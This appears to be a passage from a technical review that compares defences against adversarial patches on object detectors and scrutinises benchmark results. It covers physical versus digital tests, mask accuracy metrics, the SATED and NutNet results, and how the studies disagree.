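| Patches in the training images | AP@0.5, trained on patches and ordinary objects | AP@0.5, trained on patches only |
|---|---|---|
| Strong adversarial patches | 94.3% | 73.9% |
| Random noise | 93.6% | 47.8% |

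A locator trained on pasted patches can therefore work on printed ones, at least for drawing a box. But random noise worked almost as well as real attacks in the better version, so the detector had probably learned to find bright colours and strong texture. Most of its confident mistakes were colourful, highly textured objects. The researchers expected that patches with more natural colours could escape detection. A plain black sticker probably would too.

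### REAP

REAP takes a different approach and adds patches digitally to real street photographs, while imitating the angle and lighting of each sign. It contains 14,651 road signs in 8,433 pictures. For each sign, Hingun and colleagues did the following:

1. Take the outline of the sign from an existing mask and fit a polygon or an ellipse to it.
2. Mark four points on the outline, such as the corners of a rectangular sign, and compute the perspective transform that moves the same points on a flat drawing of the sign to these positions. Triangular signs provide only three points, so they get a simpler transform.
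3. Set β to the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values and α to the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles.

For example, if those percentiles are 0.15 and 0.55, then β is 0.15 and α is 0.4, as in the "moderate light" column above. Applying the same perspective transform to the patch's flat outline would give its exact mask.

The researchers tested the method on 44 pairs of photographs of real signs with and without a printed patch. The perspective transform placed the corners more accurately than only moving and scaling the patch, with an average error of 1.13 instead of 1.72. The best relighting method still had an average error of 0.11 in pixel values, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1. Some error is unavoidable with a single α and β for the whole sign, because they cannot represent a shadow across half of it or a printer that fades red more than blue.

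On REAP, the attacks failed on most signs. Success in simpler simulations poorly predicted success on REAP, and the lighting and the patch's position on the sign made the most difference. These results raise doubts about digital tests of attacks. Hingun and colleagues tested adversarial training as a defence but not a locator, so their results do not show whether a locator's score on pasted patches predicts its score on more realistic ones.

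### Newer photographs

Recent sets of photographs are larger but cover fewer objects. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes 5,225 frames taken from a height of about 40 metres and 2,126 from about 60 metres. They show three cars at two sites, so many frames must be nearly identical. The researchers collected them to test whether digital patches still work after printing.

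The study with the size-matched control also used measured printer colours, which suited the attack. In simulation, the attack success rate from almost directly overhead was 12.1%. The physical test, which used a diecast model car indoors, was too small to show more than that the rate was below 13.3%. The two results are compatible, so the study could not establish a gap between simulated and real patches. It did not test a defence.

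Kumar and Agarwal call their patches physical, although they printed none of them.

Training on real photographs does not always help. Zheng and colleagues retrained NAPGuard on APRICOT and tested it on two digital patches that hide people. AP fell from 52.2% to 43.9% on one and from 50.2% to 41.3% on the other. APRICOT is small and its patches make false objects appear, so the drop probably comes more from its narrow range of patches than from any drawback of photographs.

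### Thirty patches at different angles and distances

For the physical test in their 2025 benchmark, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches and took 540 frames with an iPhone 16 Pro at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, five light levels, and angles from −90 to 90 degrees. That averages 18 frames per patch, which is too few to cover every condition, since distance and light alone give 15 combinations before angle is varied.

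The attacks weakened with distance, and AP for people rose from about 60% to 85% over the range of distances. In brighter light, the attacks were less effective and the defences did better. The defences did worst within 30 degrees of head-on, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles.

This last result may reflect a stronger attack rather than a head-on patch being harder to locate. Within 30 degrees of head-on, the patch keeps at least 87% of its apparent width, so the attack should be near its strongest. AP could therefore be lowest there even if a defence removed the same share of the patch at every angle. Separating the two explanations would require a score for the masks, but the researchers report only AP for people on these frames.

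Defences that did well on digital images generally also did well on the photographs. In the printed examples, both Local Gradients Smoothing and NAPGuard remove the patch. However, Zheng and colleagues had replaced the dimming step of Local Gradients Smoothing with a complete fill, because many current patches are too smooth for the original method to remove.

PAD was the exception. It had been among the best defences on digital images, but several others beat it here. It removed the patches, but its masks often marked people as patches too.

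### A 28-centimetre patch in a hallway

Wang and colleagues tested APEX with one printed AdvPatch, 28 cm square, which two volunteers wore. A third volunteer recorded them with a handheld camera. The main test took place in a hallway at 200 lux, a fairly low indoor light level. These are the attack success rates for two of the five detectors:

| Defence | Faster R-CNN, 1 m | Faster R-CNN, 3 m | YOLOv3, 1 m | YOLOv3, 3 m |
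|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.67% | 19.29% | 29.71% | 23.38% |
| Segment and Complete | 23.67% | 19.29% | 29.71% | 23.38% |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | 15.27% | 11.39% | 16.68% | 15.43% |
| PAD | 11.18% | 8.33% | 6.54% | 11.22% |
| Jedi | 2.89% | 0.94% | 4.71% | 2.08% |
| APEX | 2.34% | 0.96% | 3.74% | 1.86% |

Segment and Complete left the rate unchanged to two decimal places on all five detectors at both distances. The simplest explanation is that its network marked nothing. The defence had nearly doubled mAP against the same attack in Wang and colleagues' digital test, so it seems to have lost all its benefit when the patch was printed. It might have done better if Wang and colleagues had trained it on photographs of printed patches, as Liu and colleagues did for their physical test.

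PAD had a higher mAP than Jedi on digital images, but Jedi was much better on the photographs. Like Zheng and colleagues, Wang and colleagues saw PAD cover parts of people's bodies. In a hiding attack, this directly harms PAD's result, because a missed person counts as a successful attack whether the patch or the defence hid them. Testing PAD on photographs of the same people without a patch would separate the two causes.

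The missing compression cue may contribute to PAD's mistakes, but it cannot fully explain them, because clean digital images also lack the cue and PAD lowered AP on them by only 1.3 points in the benchmark. Perhaps people fill more of the frame in the real photographs, so the highest 20% of values, which PAD keeps, fall on clothes and faces, but neither study tested this.

Wang and colleagues repeated the APEX test with YOLOv3 at 3 metres under different lighting. The attack success rate was 1.97% in a laboratory at 500 lux, 3.98% on a balcony at 1,000 lux and 3.21% outdoors at 10,000 lux. Clothing affected the rate more than lighting did, with 3.95% for black clothes, 6.28% for striped and 6.97% for checked. They call the effect of clothing limited, but the rate for checked clothes is more than three times the 1.86% in the hallway. Very dark scenes remained a failure case.

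Without a defence, the attack succeeded in fewer than 30% of cases on every detector, so the good defences are hard to rank. On Faster R-CNN at 1 metre, APEX beat Jedi by only 0.55 percentage points. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a single awkward movement could account for a difference of that size. Both methods did work far better than Segment and Complete on this patch.

### Eleven successful attacks

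The margins are even smaller on APRICOT. Liu and colleagues trained Segment and Complete on the photographs of 54 patches and tested it on 138 photographs of the other six, taken by different volunteers. They counted an attack as successful only if the detector reported the chosen object at the patch with a confidence above 0.3. The defence reduced the attack success rate from 7.97% to 2.17%, or from 11 photographs to three.

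Jing, Wang and colleagues, in *False Positives Matter* (2026), used APRICOT to test SATED, which uses a multimodal language model to look for regions that do not belong in the scene. Some of the same researchers had developed PAD. They report these attack success rates:

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 7.97% |
| Segment and Complete, not trained on APRICOT | 6.31% |
| Jedi | 4.21% |
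| NutNet | 2.29% |
| SATED | 2.25% |
| Segment and Complete, trained on APRICOT | 2.17% |

SATED and NutNet both came close to the specially trained defence without any training on patches. Each of the 138 photographs accounts for 0.72 percentage points, so the last three rows are effectively equal.

The rates may not all come from the same photographs. A single run could not give 2.25%, since three successes out of 138 give 2.17% and four give 2.90%. Averaging three runs, as Jing and colleagues did for their final results, could not give it either, since the nearest possible values are 2.17% and 2.42%. The undefended and specially trained rates match those of Liu and colleagues exactly, so the newer figures were probably measured on a different selection of photographs.

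Researchers would have more successful attacks to study if they counted any false object as a success. By that standard, attacks on Faster R-CNN succeeded in 38% of cases across all the photographs in the original APRICOT test, compared with 11% when only the chosen object counted. Researchers would then need harmless printed shapes as a control, to find out how many of the false objects are due to the adversarial pattern.

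### Who measured the mask

Most of these tests measured the model's output and did not score the mask:

| Study | Real photographs | Evidence about location | Evidence about the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braunegg and colleagues | 873 in the test set | AP for boxes around patches | How often detectors reported false objects |
| Liu and colleagues | 138 | No score | Attack success rate |
| Zheng and colleagues | 540 | Inspection of masks by eye | AP for people |
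| Wang and colleagues | Video frames of two people | Example pictures | Attack success rate |
| Jing and colleagues | APRICOT | Share of marked pixels outside the patch | Attack success rate |

Jing and colleagues come closest to measuring mask accuracy. In 89.1% of the APRICOT photographs, no more than 1% of the pixels that SATED marked lay outside the patch. Mask precision was therefore at least 0.99 in those photographs, but a mask that covered only a small corner of the patch could score just as well. Jing and colleagues also recorded videos of printed patches, but they show only example masks for these and report no scores.

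None of the five studies reports the coverage or IoU of pixel masks on real photographs. APEX's location scores come only from digital images, and the hallway test does not show how much of the printed patch its masks covered.

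## 2025 and 2026: what errors in the mask cost

Studies of printed patches seldom measure mask accuracy, so the best evidence on the effects of inaccurate masks comes from digital images. Two studies measured both the masks and the detectors' output. Zheng and colleagues conclude that mask accuracy poorly predicts how well a defence protects a detector, but Jing and colleagues argue that detector scores miss much of the damage that inaccurate masks do to an image.

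### Eleven defences under the same conditions

Earlier papers had tested their defences against different attacks, with patches of different sizes in different places. To compare 11 defences fairly, Zheng and colleagues took 1,000 pictures of people from INRIA and COCO and resized them to 416 by 416 pixels. They made 94 patches with 13 attack methods, optimising each patch against one of 11 detectors with full access to that detector. They put hiding patches on every person in a picture. The resulting dataset has 94,000 images.

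The next table covers seven of the nine defences without a certificate. AP is calculated for people only and averaged over the 11 detectors. "Lowest" is the worst result for any combination of attack and detector.

| Defence | AP under attack | Lowest | AP on clean images | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | – | 92.7% | – |
| NutNet | 76.5% | 55.8% | 89.4% | 0.07 |
| PAD | 76.1% | 41.0% | 91.4% | about 30 |
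| NAPGuard | 75.9% | 46.9% | 92.7% | 0.46 |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | 71.6% | 29.6% | 86.6% | 0.83 |
| Segment and Complete | 60.9% | 20.6% | 92.7% | 0.04 |
| Jedi | 58.9% | 19.0% | 87.9% | 3.4 |
| DIFFender | 56.2% | 12.0% | 86.6% | 12.2 |

The top three average within 0.6 points of each other. NutNet has a better worst case and runs faster than the other two, and it left the lowest attack success rate. But it lowered AP on clean images by over three points, while NAPGuard barely lowered it.

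### The best masks and the best protection

NAPGuard's masks were by far the most accurate, while NutNet's were only average. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that accurate masks do not guarantee good protection. The table shows results for three of their attacks, with IoU in per cent: T-SEA (noisy patches), TC-EGA (a texture) and GNAP (a patch resembling a dog).

| Defence | T-SEA, AP | T-SEA, IoU | TC-EGA, AP | TC-EGA, IoU | GNAP, AP | GNAP, IoU |
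|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.57 | – | 44.41 | – | 73.48 | – |
| NAPGuard | 79.21 | 77.18 | 68.20 | 49.23 | 81.26 | 10.59 |
| PAD | 73.55 | 23.88 | 72.78 | 21.38 | 83.15 | 25.45 |
| NutNet | 68.03 | 18.05 | 80.16 | 43.79 | 80.50 | 38.86 |
| Segment and Complete | 48.79 | 21.22 | 58.75 | 31.84 | 73.47 | 0.07 |
| DIFFender | 47.58 | 8.40 | 59.98 | 11.87 | 67.51 | 13.80 |

Against T-SEA, PAD's AP came within six points of NAPGuard's, although its IoU was 24%, less than a third of NAPGuard's. If PAD's masks covered the patches completely, they would be about four times as large as the patches. That fits the example masks, in which PAD marks large areas of background.

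Still, the two scores are related. Across the six defences in the full comparison, the rank correlation between AP and IoU ranges from 0.43 to 0.83 over the five attacks, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Six defences are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. Mask accuracy is a rough guide to which defences will do well, but it doesn't reliably identify the best one.

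Zheng and colleagues recommend judging defences by the AP of the attacked object, because it agrees closely with the attack success rate. That agreement is nearly automatic, since both are computed from the detector's boxes.

They also found that defences locate larger patches more accurately, but AP for people is lower after the defence. A larger patch is probably a stronger attack and covers more of the person. So when patch sizes vary, better masks can coincide with worse detection without causing it.

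The average IoU also depends on whether it is taken per picture or over pooled pixels. Suppose two pictures each contain a 400-pixel patch, and a defence marks both patches fully but also marks 7,600 pixels of background in the second picture. The two IoUs are 1 and 0.05, with a mean of 0.53. Pooling the pixels of both pictures first gives 800 / 8,400, or 0.10. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a pooled IoU below the mean indicates that a defence mistakes background for patch, and PAD shows this pattern.

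NutNet does not, although the supplement describes it as prone to the same mistake. The check may fail when a defence marks some background in every picture. Pooling makes no difference if each picture has the same share of false positives.

### Natural-looking patches and retraining

Most defences raised AP only slightly against GNAP and DM-NAP, the two attacks with dog-like patches, partly because these attacks lowered AP less than others did. If the clean AP of 92.7% is the ceiling, a perfect defence could gain 19 points against GNAP and 56 against T-SEA. PAD recovered half of the lost AP against GNAP and two thirds against T-SEA, while NAPGuard recovered 40% and 76%. The dog-like patches are still harder to counter, but the difference is smaller when gains are measured as a share of the lost AP.

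Zheng and colleagues also checked the assumption behind NAPGuard that fine detail gives a patch away. They found little difference in fine detail between natural-looking and noisy patches. They then compared the patches using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features of a standard network. For patches made against Faster R-CNN, the FID between any two of three noisy attacks was 57 to 75, and the FID between the dog-like patches and each of those attacks was 149 to 173.

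They conclude that defences perform poorly against natural-looking patches because these lie far from the patches the defences were trained on. The TC-EGA patches made against YOLOv2 support this conclusion. They are noisy rather than natural-looking, but they lay at a distance of 142 to 163 from the other noisy patches, and NAPGuard's AP against them was 47.5%, compared with 72.9% against T-SEA.

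The explanation fits trained detectors such as NAPGuard better than NutNet, which learns what ordinary images look like. The dog-like patches made against Faster R-CNN were further from clean images than the noisy ones, so NutNet should detect them more easily. As expected, its masks were more accurate for GNAP than for T-SEA, but they were less accurate for DM-NAP.

If unfamiliar patches are the problem, training on a wider range of patches should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on their dataset, including Adyolo, a version of the YOLO detector with an extra class for patches. They kept AdvCloak and AdvTshirt out of the training images to test the defences on unfamiliar patches. The table gives AP for people before and after retraining.

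| Defence | T-SEA | DM-NAP | AdvCloak, unfamiliar | AdvTshirt, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment and Complete | 51.8 → 71.6 | 68.5 → 76.5 | 4.2 → 71.3 | 34.3 → 64.5 |
| Adyolo | 66.6 → 72.5 | 69.3 → 76.8 | 18.3 → 22.4 | 8.2 → 37.5 |
| NAPGuard | 83.6 → 86.3 | 71.4 → 85.7 | 52.2 → 73.2 | 50.2 → 70.9 |

The average gain over all seven attacks was 15.1 points, or 12.5 without the 67-point rise of Segment and Complete against AdvCloak. Training on the older and much smaller NAPGuard dataset had already raised Segment and Complete's score against AdvCloak to 63.2%. The new dataset made more difference for AdvTshirt, where the score was 64.5%, compared with 45.1% using NAPGuard.

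Retraining also casts doubt on the supplement's explanation that NAPGuard does worse on irregular patches because its boxes are rectangular. NAPGuard's AP was 78.5% for square patches and 74.1% to 77.4% for round, dog-shaped and cartoon ones. It was much lower, at 52.2%, for AdvCloak, which is rectangular. An unfamiliar pattern seems to have lowered NAPGuard's AP much more than an irregular outline did.

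### Certified defences and informed attackers

Two of the 11 defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, are certified. ObjectSeeker masks many possible patch locations in turn without first estimating where the patch is. With one T-SEA patch and the YOLOv3 detector, ObjectSeeker reached an AP of 69.2% and DetectorGuard 68.5%, while NutNet and NAPGuard both reached 87.4%. With three patches, NutNet still reached 82.1%. Zheng and colleagues give no three-patch result for either certified defence, and they note that the computation ObjectSeeker needs grows exponentially with the number of patches.

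These scores put the certified defences at a disadvantage, because AP against one attack does not measure their guarantee. The scores do show how much AP a user gives up on ordinary attacks to get that guarantee.

The uncertified defences varied widely in how well they resisted attackers who knew about them. Segment and Complete was easy to bypass, as was Local Gradients Smoothing. PAD lost little of its effectiveness, and DIFFender was more robust than NutNet, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the randomness of DIFFender's diffusion model. Jedi and a similar method called Zmask also remained effective, since a patch that avoids the properties they detect tends to lose its effect.

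However, the attacks were not equally strong. For five of the defences, Zheng and colleagues repeated the adaptive attack from the original paper. They could not optimise a patch directly against PAD's segmentation model, so they attacked PAD indirectly. PAD may be robust, or it may only have looked robust because the indirect attack was weak, as Local Gradients Smoothing once did under a weak adaptive test.

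### Six measures for a mask

Jing and colleagues propose six measures of the damage a defense does to the rest of a picture when it removes a patch. In their examples, NutNet, PAD and Jedi removed the patch but also erased faces and shop windows. The detector still found the people, so its score did not change, but the erased parts were lost to anyone who needed them.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
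| False positive pixel ratio | Of all the pixels marked in all images, the share outside the patches |
| False positive image ratio | The share of images with more than one false positive pixel for every ten correctly marked pixels |
| Patch recall | The share of patches with coverage of at least 0.5 |
| Recalled mIoA | The mean coverage of those patches |
| mIoU | The mean IoU over all images |
| mPrecision | The mean mask precision over all images |

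They tested five defences on INRIA images with patches that include a flower and the cartoon character Ivysaur. The results for the flower are below, in per cent, with their own defence, SATED, in the last column.

| Measure | Segment and Complete | Jedi | PAD | NutNet | SATED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive pixels | 3.44 | 80.06 | 61.53 | 63.61 | 1.35 |
| False positive images | 5.90 | 14.58 | 87.50 | 99.65 | 1.04 |
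| Patch recall | 4.11 | 5.19 | 55.19 | 85.42 | 84.82 |
| Recalled mIoA | 76.02 | 79.41 | 79.43 | 83.15 | 86.54 |
| mIoU | 3.26 | 1.64 | 27.89 | 37.74 | 83.77 |
| mPrecision | 57.93 | 3.25 | 40.22 | 44.79 | 96.57 |

False positives and recall have to be read together. Segment and Complete has few false positives because it marks very little, as its recall of 4% shows. NutNet found slightly more flower patches than SATED, but it also marked noticeable false positives in 99.65% of the images, which is all but one of the 288 in the INRIA test set. The figure was the same for Ivysaur.

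That number alone overstates the problem, because the limit for a "noticeable" false positive is low. For a patch of 60 by 60 pixels, a mask that covers the whole patch can include up to 360 false pixels. Extending the mask one pixel beyond the patch on every side adds 244 pixels, which is within the limit, but extending it two pixels adds 496, and the image counts as a false positive. The few extra pixels that PatchZero adds on purpose would also count as false pixels here.

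NutNet's errors were much larger than that. Of the pixels it marked, 63.61% were outside the patches, and PAD's proportion was almost the same.

### SATED

Jing and colleagues blame most false positives on a lack of semantic understanding. A face and a patch can both stand out from their surroundings, but only the face belongs on a person. SATED therefore starts with a multimodal language model, which takes an image and text as input and produces text. It works in three stages:

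1. The language model receives the image and a prompt that describes a patch as small, meant to mislead, and unrelated to the scene in content or style. It searches the image, checks how each candidate relates to its surroundings, and reconsiders any that seem to fit. It then outputs an explanation, a box and a point for each remaining patch, and an instruction for repainting.
2. A version of the Segment Anything Model turns each box and point into an exact outline.
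3. An image-generating model repaints the marked region according to the instruction, such as removing the flower-like patches from the four people.

Jing and colleagues trained none of these models for the task. The check on how candidates relate to their surroundings made a modest difference. Without it, the share of false positive pixels rose from 3.7% to 4.4% for Ivysaur and from 2.5% to 6.7% for another cartoon character. Most of SATED's advantage over NutNet and PAD therefore comes from the language model's first search and the precise outlines.

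Across 11 kinds of patch, SATED raised the average mAP from 69.5% without a defence to 92.3% with Faster R-CNN, from 67.1% to 92.9% with YOLOv8n, and from 80.7% to 90.5% with the transformer-based detector DETR. PAD came second, with 87.0%, 84.1% and 87.9%. SATED hardly changed the scores on clean images.

The only evidence on attackers who know about the defence is one sentence in which Jing and colleagues say their adaptive attack on SATED had almost no effect. They give neither the attack's design nor any figures. A patch that belongs in the scene, such as a printed picture on a T-shirt, would be an obvious difficulty for SATED. Jing and colleagues also don't report how long the three large models take per image.

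SATED may have an advantage over methods that detect texture on the plain road-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, because a black rectangle on a stop sign is out of place however smooth it is. Neither study tested this. A language model might also mark harmless graffiti, which is just as out of place.

### How much of the gain comes from the mask

SATED produces better masks than PAD, and it inpaints the masked areas, while PAD fills them with black. Jing and colleagues tested SATED's masks with three different fills, which separates the effect of the masks from the effect of the fill. Their scores for the full method in this test match those for YOLOv8n, so the table compares them with the other YOLOv8n results. OBJ and P1 to P3 are their names for four of the patches.

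| Patch | No defence | PAD's masks, black | SATED's masks, black | SATED's masks, older inpainting | SATED's masks, its own inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBJ | 56.7% | 87.5% | 89.9% | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| P1 | 68.5% | 70.7% | 83.8% | 79.6% | 90.6% |
| P2 | 50.9% | 74.8% | 79.3% | 87.1% | 92.6% |
| P3 | 51.8% | 78.7% | 79.6% | 84.6% | 91.8% |

On P2, SATED raised mAP from 50.9% to 79.3% by finding the patch and painting it black. Repainting the same region with the image-generating model instead added another 13.3 points. With that repainting, SATED beat PAD by 17.8 points, but its lead was only 4.5 points when both methods used black. SATED's better masks added less than one point on P3 and 13 points on P1.

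For three of the four patches, much better masks improved the detector's results only a little, much as Zheng and colleagues would expect. P1 is different, although the mask scores do not fully explain why. PAD found 71% of the P1 patches and SATED found 81%, but PAD's masks covered an average of 75% of each patch it found, compared with 92% for SATED's. Enough of the pattern may have remained uncovered to keep disrupting the detector, as seems to have happened with PatchZero.

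The two groups also disagree about what to fill the masked area with. In their supplement, Zheng and colleagues report that black works better than grey, that inpainting gives mixed results, and that the choice has little effect overall. In SATED's tests, the older inpainting method did better than black on P2 and P3 but worse on the other two patches. Only the image-generating model did better than black on all four. The disagreement may therefore be due to the quality of the inpainting and the accuracy of the masks, since inpainting needs enough of the surrounding image to work from.

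The gain is hard to attribute because SATED's last stage encodes the whole image and decodes a new one. Unless the defence copies the original pixels back outside the mask, the decoder may change them slightly, which could weaken any part of the patch left there. Measuring SATED's result with those pixels restored would show how much this contributes to the gain.

A black rectangle also hides part of the person, so a detector can fail even after a defence has removed every adversarial pixel. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proposes a way to measure the effect of covering part of the person when testing attacks. The experimenter covers the same area with a plain grey patch, keeps only the images in which the detector still finds the person, and counts how many of those it misses with the adversarial patch. Suppose the detector misses the person in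 60 of 100 images with the adversarial patch, and in only 20, all among those 60, with the grey one. The ordinary attack success rate is 60%, but the corrected rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%. The grey patch harms detectors that draw tight boxes the most, because the box shifts when the middle of the person disappears.

A similar control would help in evaluating defences. On P2, black fill left mAP 17 points below its clean level. Covering clean images with black squares in the same places would show how many of those points would be lost even with an oracle mask.

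### Where false positives cost nothing

Person AP depends on the boxes around people. An erased wall affects it only if the detector needed the wall to recognise someone.

For example, a person's box might measure 100 by 250 pixels, with a 60 by 60 pixel patch on the chest, and a mask might cover the patch and 10,800 other pixels. If those other pixels are all background, the mask hides only the part of the person under the patch. If they are all inside the box, the mask erases another 43% of the box. The IoU is 0.25 in both cases. No measure based on counting pixels can distinguish them, which helps explain why IoU and AP diverge.

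In some tests, false positives even improve the score. To test appearing attacks, Zheng and colleagues pasted patches that imitate people into pictures without people, so a lower AP meant a better defence. PAD and NutNet both reached a perfect 0.0% on all six detectors, but so would a defence that blacked out the entire picture.

False positives can still harm person detection when they fall on people, which is probably why Wang and colleagues measured a lower mAP for APEX without its boundary map.

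### Where false positives are expensive

Semantic segmentation labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on, so every erased pixel can cause an error. Jing and colleagues used noisy patches to attack BiSeNet, a segmentation network, on CityScapes, a set of street photographs. The comparison is useful because every defence whose masks they scored found all the patches, so the masks differed mainly in their false positives. mIoU measures how well the network's labels match the true ones, averaged over the classes.

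| Defence | False positive pixels | mIoU, patch of 150 × 300 | mIoU, patch of 300 × 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.4% | 40.6% |
| SATED | 0.4% | 62.0% | 52.8% |
| Segment and Complete | 10.4% | 58.5% | 50.1% |
| PAD | 57.5% | 55.5% | 50.2% |
| NutNet | 65.8% | 52.3% | 43.9% |
| Jedi | 80.6% | 51.7% | 43.8% |

With the smaller patch, defences with fewer false positives do better, without exception. PAD gains almost nothing, and the network performs worse with NutNet or Jedi than with no defence at all. With the larger patch, every defence helps, because the attack does more damage that a defence can undo. The defences fill their masks in different ways, which could account for some of the gaps between them, but the ranking with the smaller patch is the clearest support for the view that false positives matter.

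*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defended OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that controls robots, on 40 simulated tasks. It looks for regions that hold the model's attention, discounts the robot's own arm, and tries up to nine ways of altering each region. It favors the edit that draws the most attention away from the region and makes the model's next action more certain. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels reduced the share of completed runs from 68.8% to zero.

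| Defence | Mask IoU | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| PAD | 37.7% | 40.8% |
| RECLAIM, grey fill only | 32.0% | 37.5% |
| RECLAIM, inpainting only | 49.4% | 47.9% |
| RECLAIM, all fills | 50.8% | 52.9% |

Versions with better masks completed more runs. The masks may not account for the whole increase, since the versions differ in other ways and a robot that goes off course sees different images. Choosing among all the fills instead of always inpainting raised the completion rate by five points with nearly the same IoU. With 240 runs per row, that five-point gain could be due to chance, but the 12-point difference between PAD and the full method probably is not.

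Zhu and colleagues also measured how much needless edits hurt performance. A plain grey patch did almost no harm to an undefended robot, which completed 67.9% of its runs. With the defence on, the completion rate fell to 59.2%. Nearly all of the drop came from two of the four task groups, and the rate in the group with the longest tasks fell from 53.3% to 28.3%. The masks barely overlapped the grey patch, so most of the edits must have fallen elsewhere. Each edit may hide something the robot needs for its next movement, and this has more chances to happen in a long task.

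### NutNet in the two studies

Zheng and colleagues rank NutNet first, but Jing and colleagues rank it near the bottom. The table compares their results for Faster R-CNN, which both tested. The right-hand column is the average over Jing and colleagues' 11 patches.

| Defence | AP, Zheng and colleagues | mAP, Jing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 69.5% |
| Segment and Complete | 65.8% | 74.3% |
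| Jedi | 68.1% | 70.9% |
| PAD | 80.1% | 87.0% |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | 80.6% | 73.9% |
| NutNet | 84.0% | 69.2% |

Jing and colleagues ran 33 tests across all three detectors, and NutNet scored worse than no defence in 22 of them. False positives alone cannot explain this, because PAD had nearly as many and scored far better.

The strength of the attacks explains part of the difference. Zheng and colleagues optimised patches against each detector, while the patches in the second study were often much weaker. The flower lowered YOLOv8n's mAP only from 96.4% to 94.2%, so even a perfect defence could recover only 2.2 points. NutNet found 85% of the flowers but erased so much else that mAP fell to 86.2%. In the first study, NutNet also lowered the AP of YOLOv7, the detector that best resisted the attacks, from 65.1% to 63.7%.

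But weaker attacks should also leave a higher score after the defence, and NutNet's score on Faster R-CNN was 15 points lower in the second study. The choice of patches probably contributed. NutNet found only 8% of the P1 patches, so it left the attack in place and erased parts of the ordinary scene as well. In the first study, it raised AP by seven to ten points against the dog-like patches.

Image size could also explain the difference. Zheng and colleagues used 416 by 416 pixel pictures, the size for which Lin and colleagues designed NutNet's blocks. On larger pictures the same blocks would cover a smaller part of each object, and Jing and colleagues do not state the size they used. They also do not say which version of NutNet they ran or how they set its thresholds, whereas Zheng and colleagues name their version. A simple coding error seems less likely, because on clean pictures both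 groups found a small loss with Faster R-CNN and a larger one, of four to six points, with DETR-family detectors.

Running the same copy of NutNet on both sets of patches, at the same image size, would show whether the patches or the set-up caused the difference. Adding an oracle mask with the same fill would show how much of NutNet's loss comes from its masks, but neither study reports that test.
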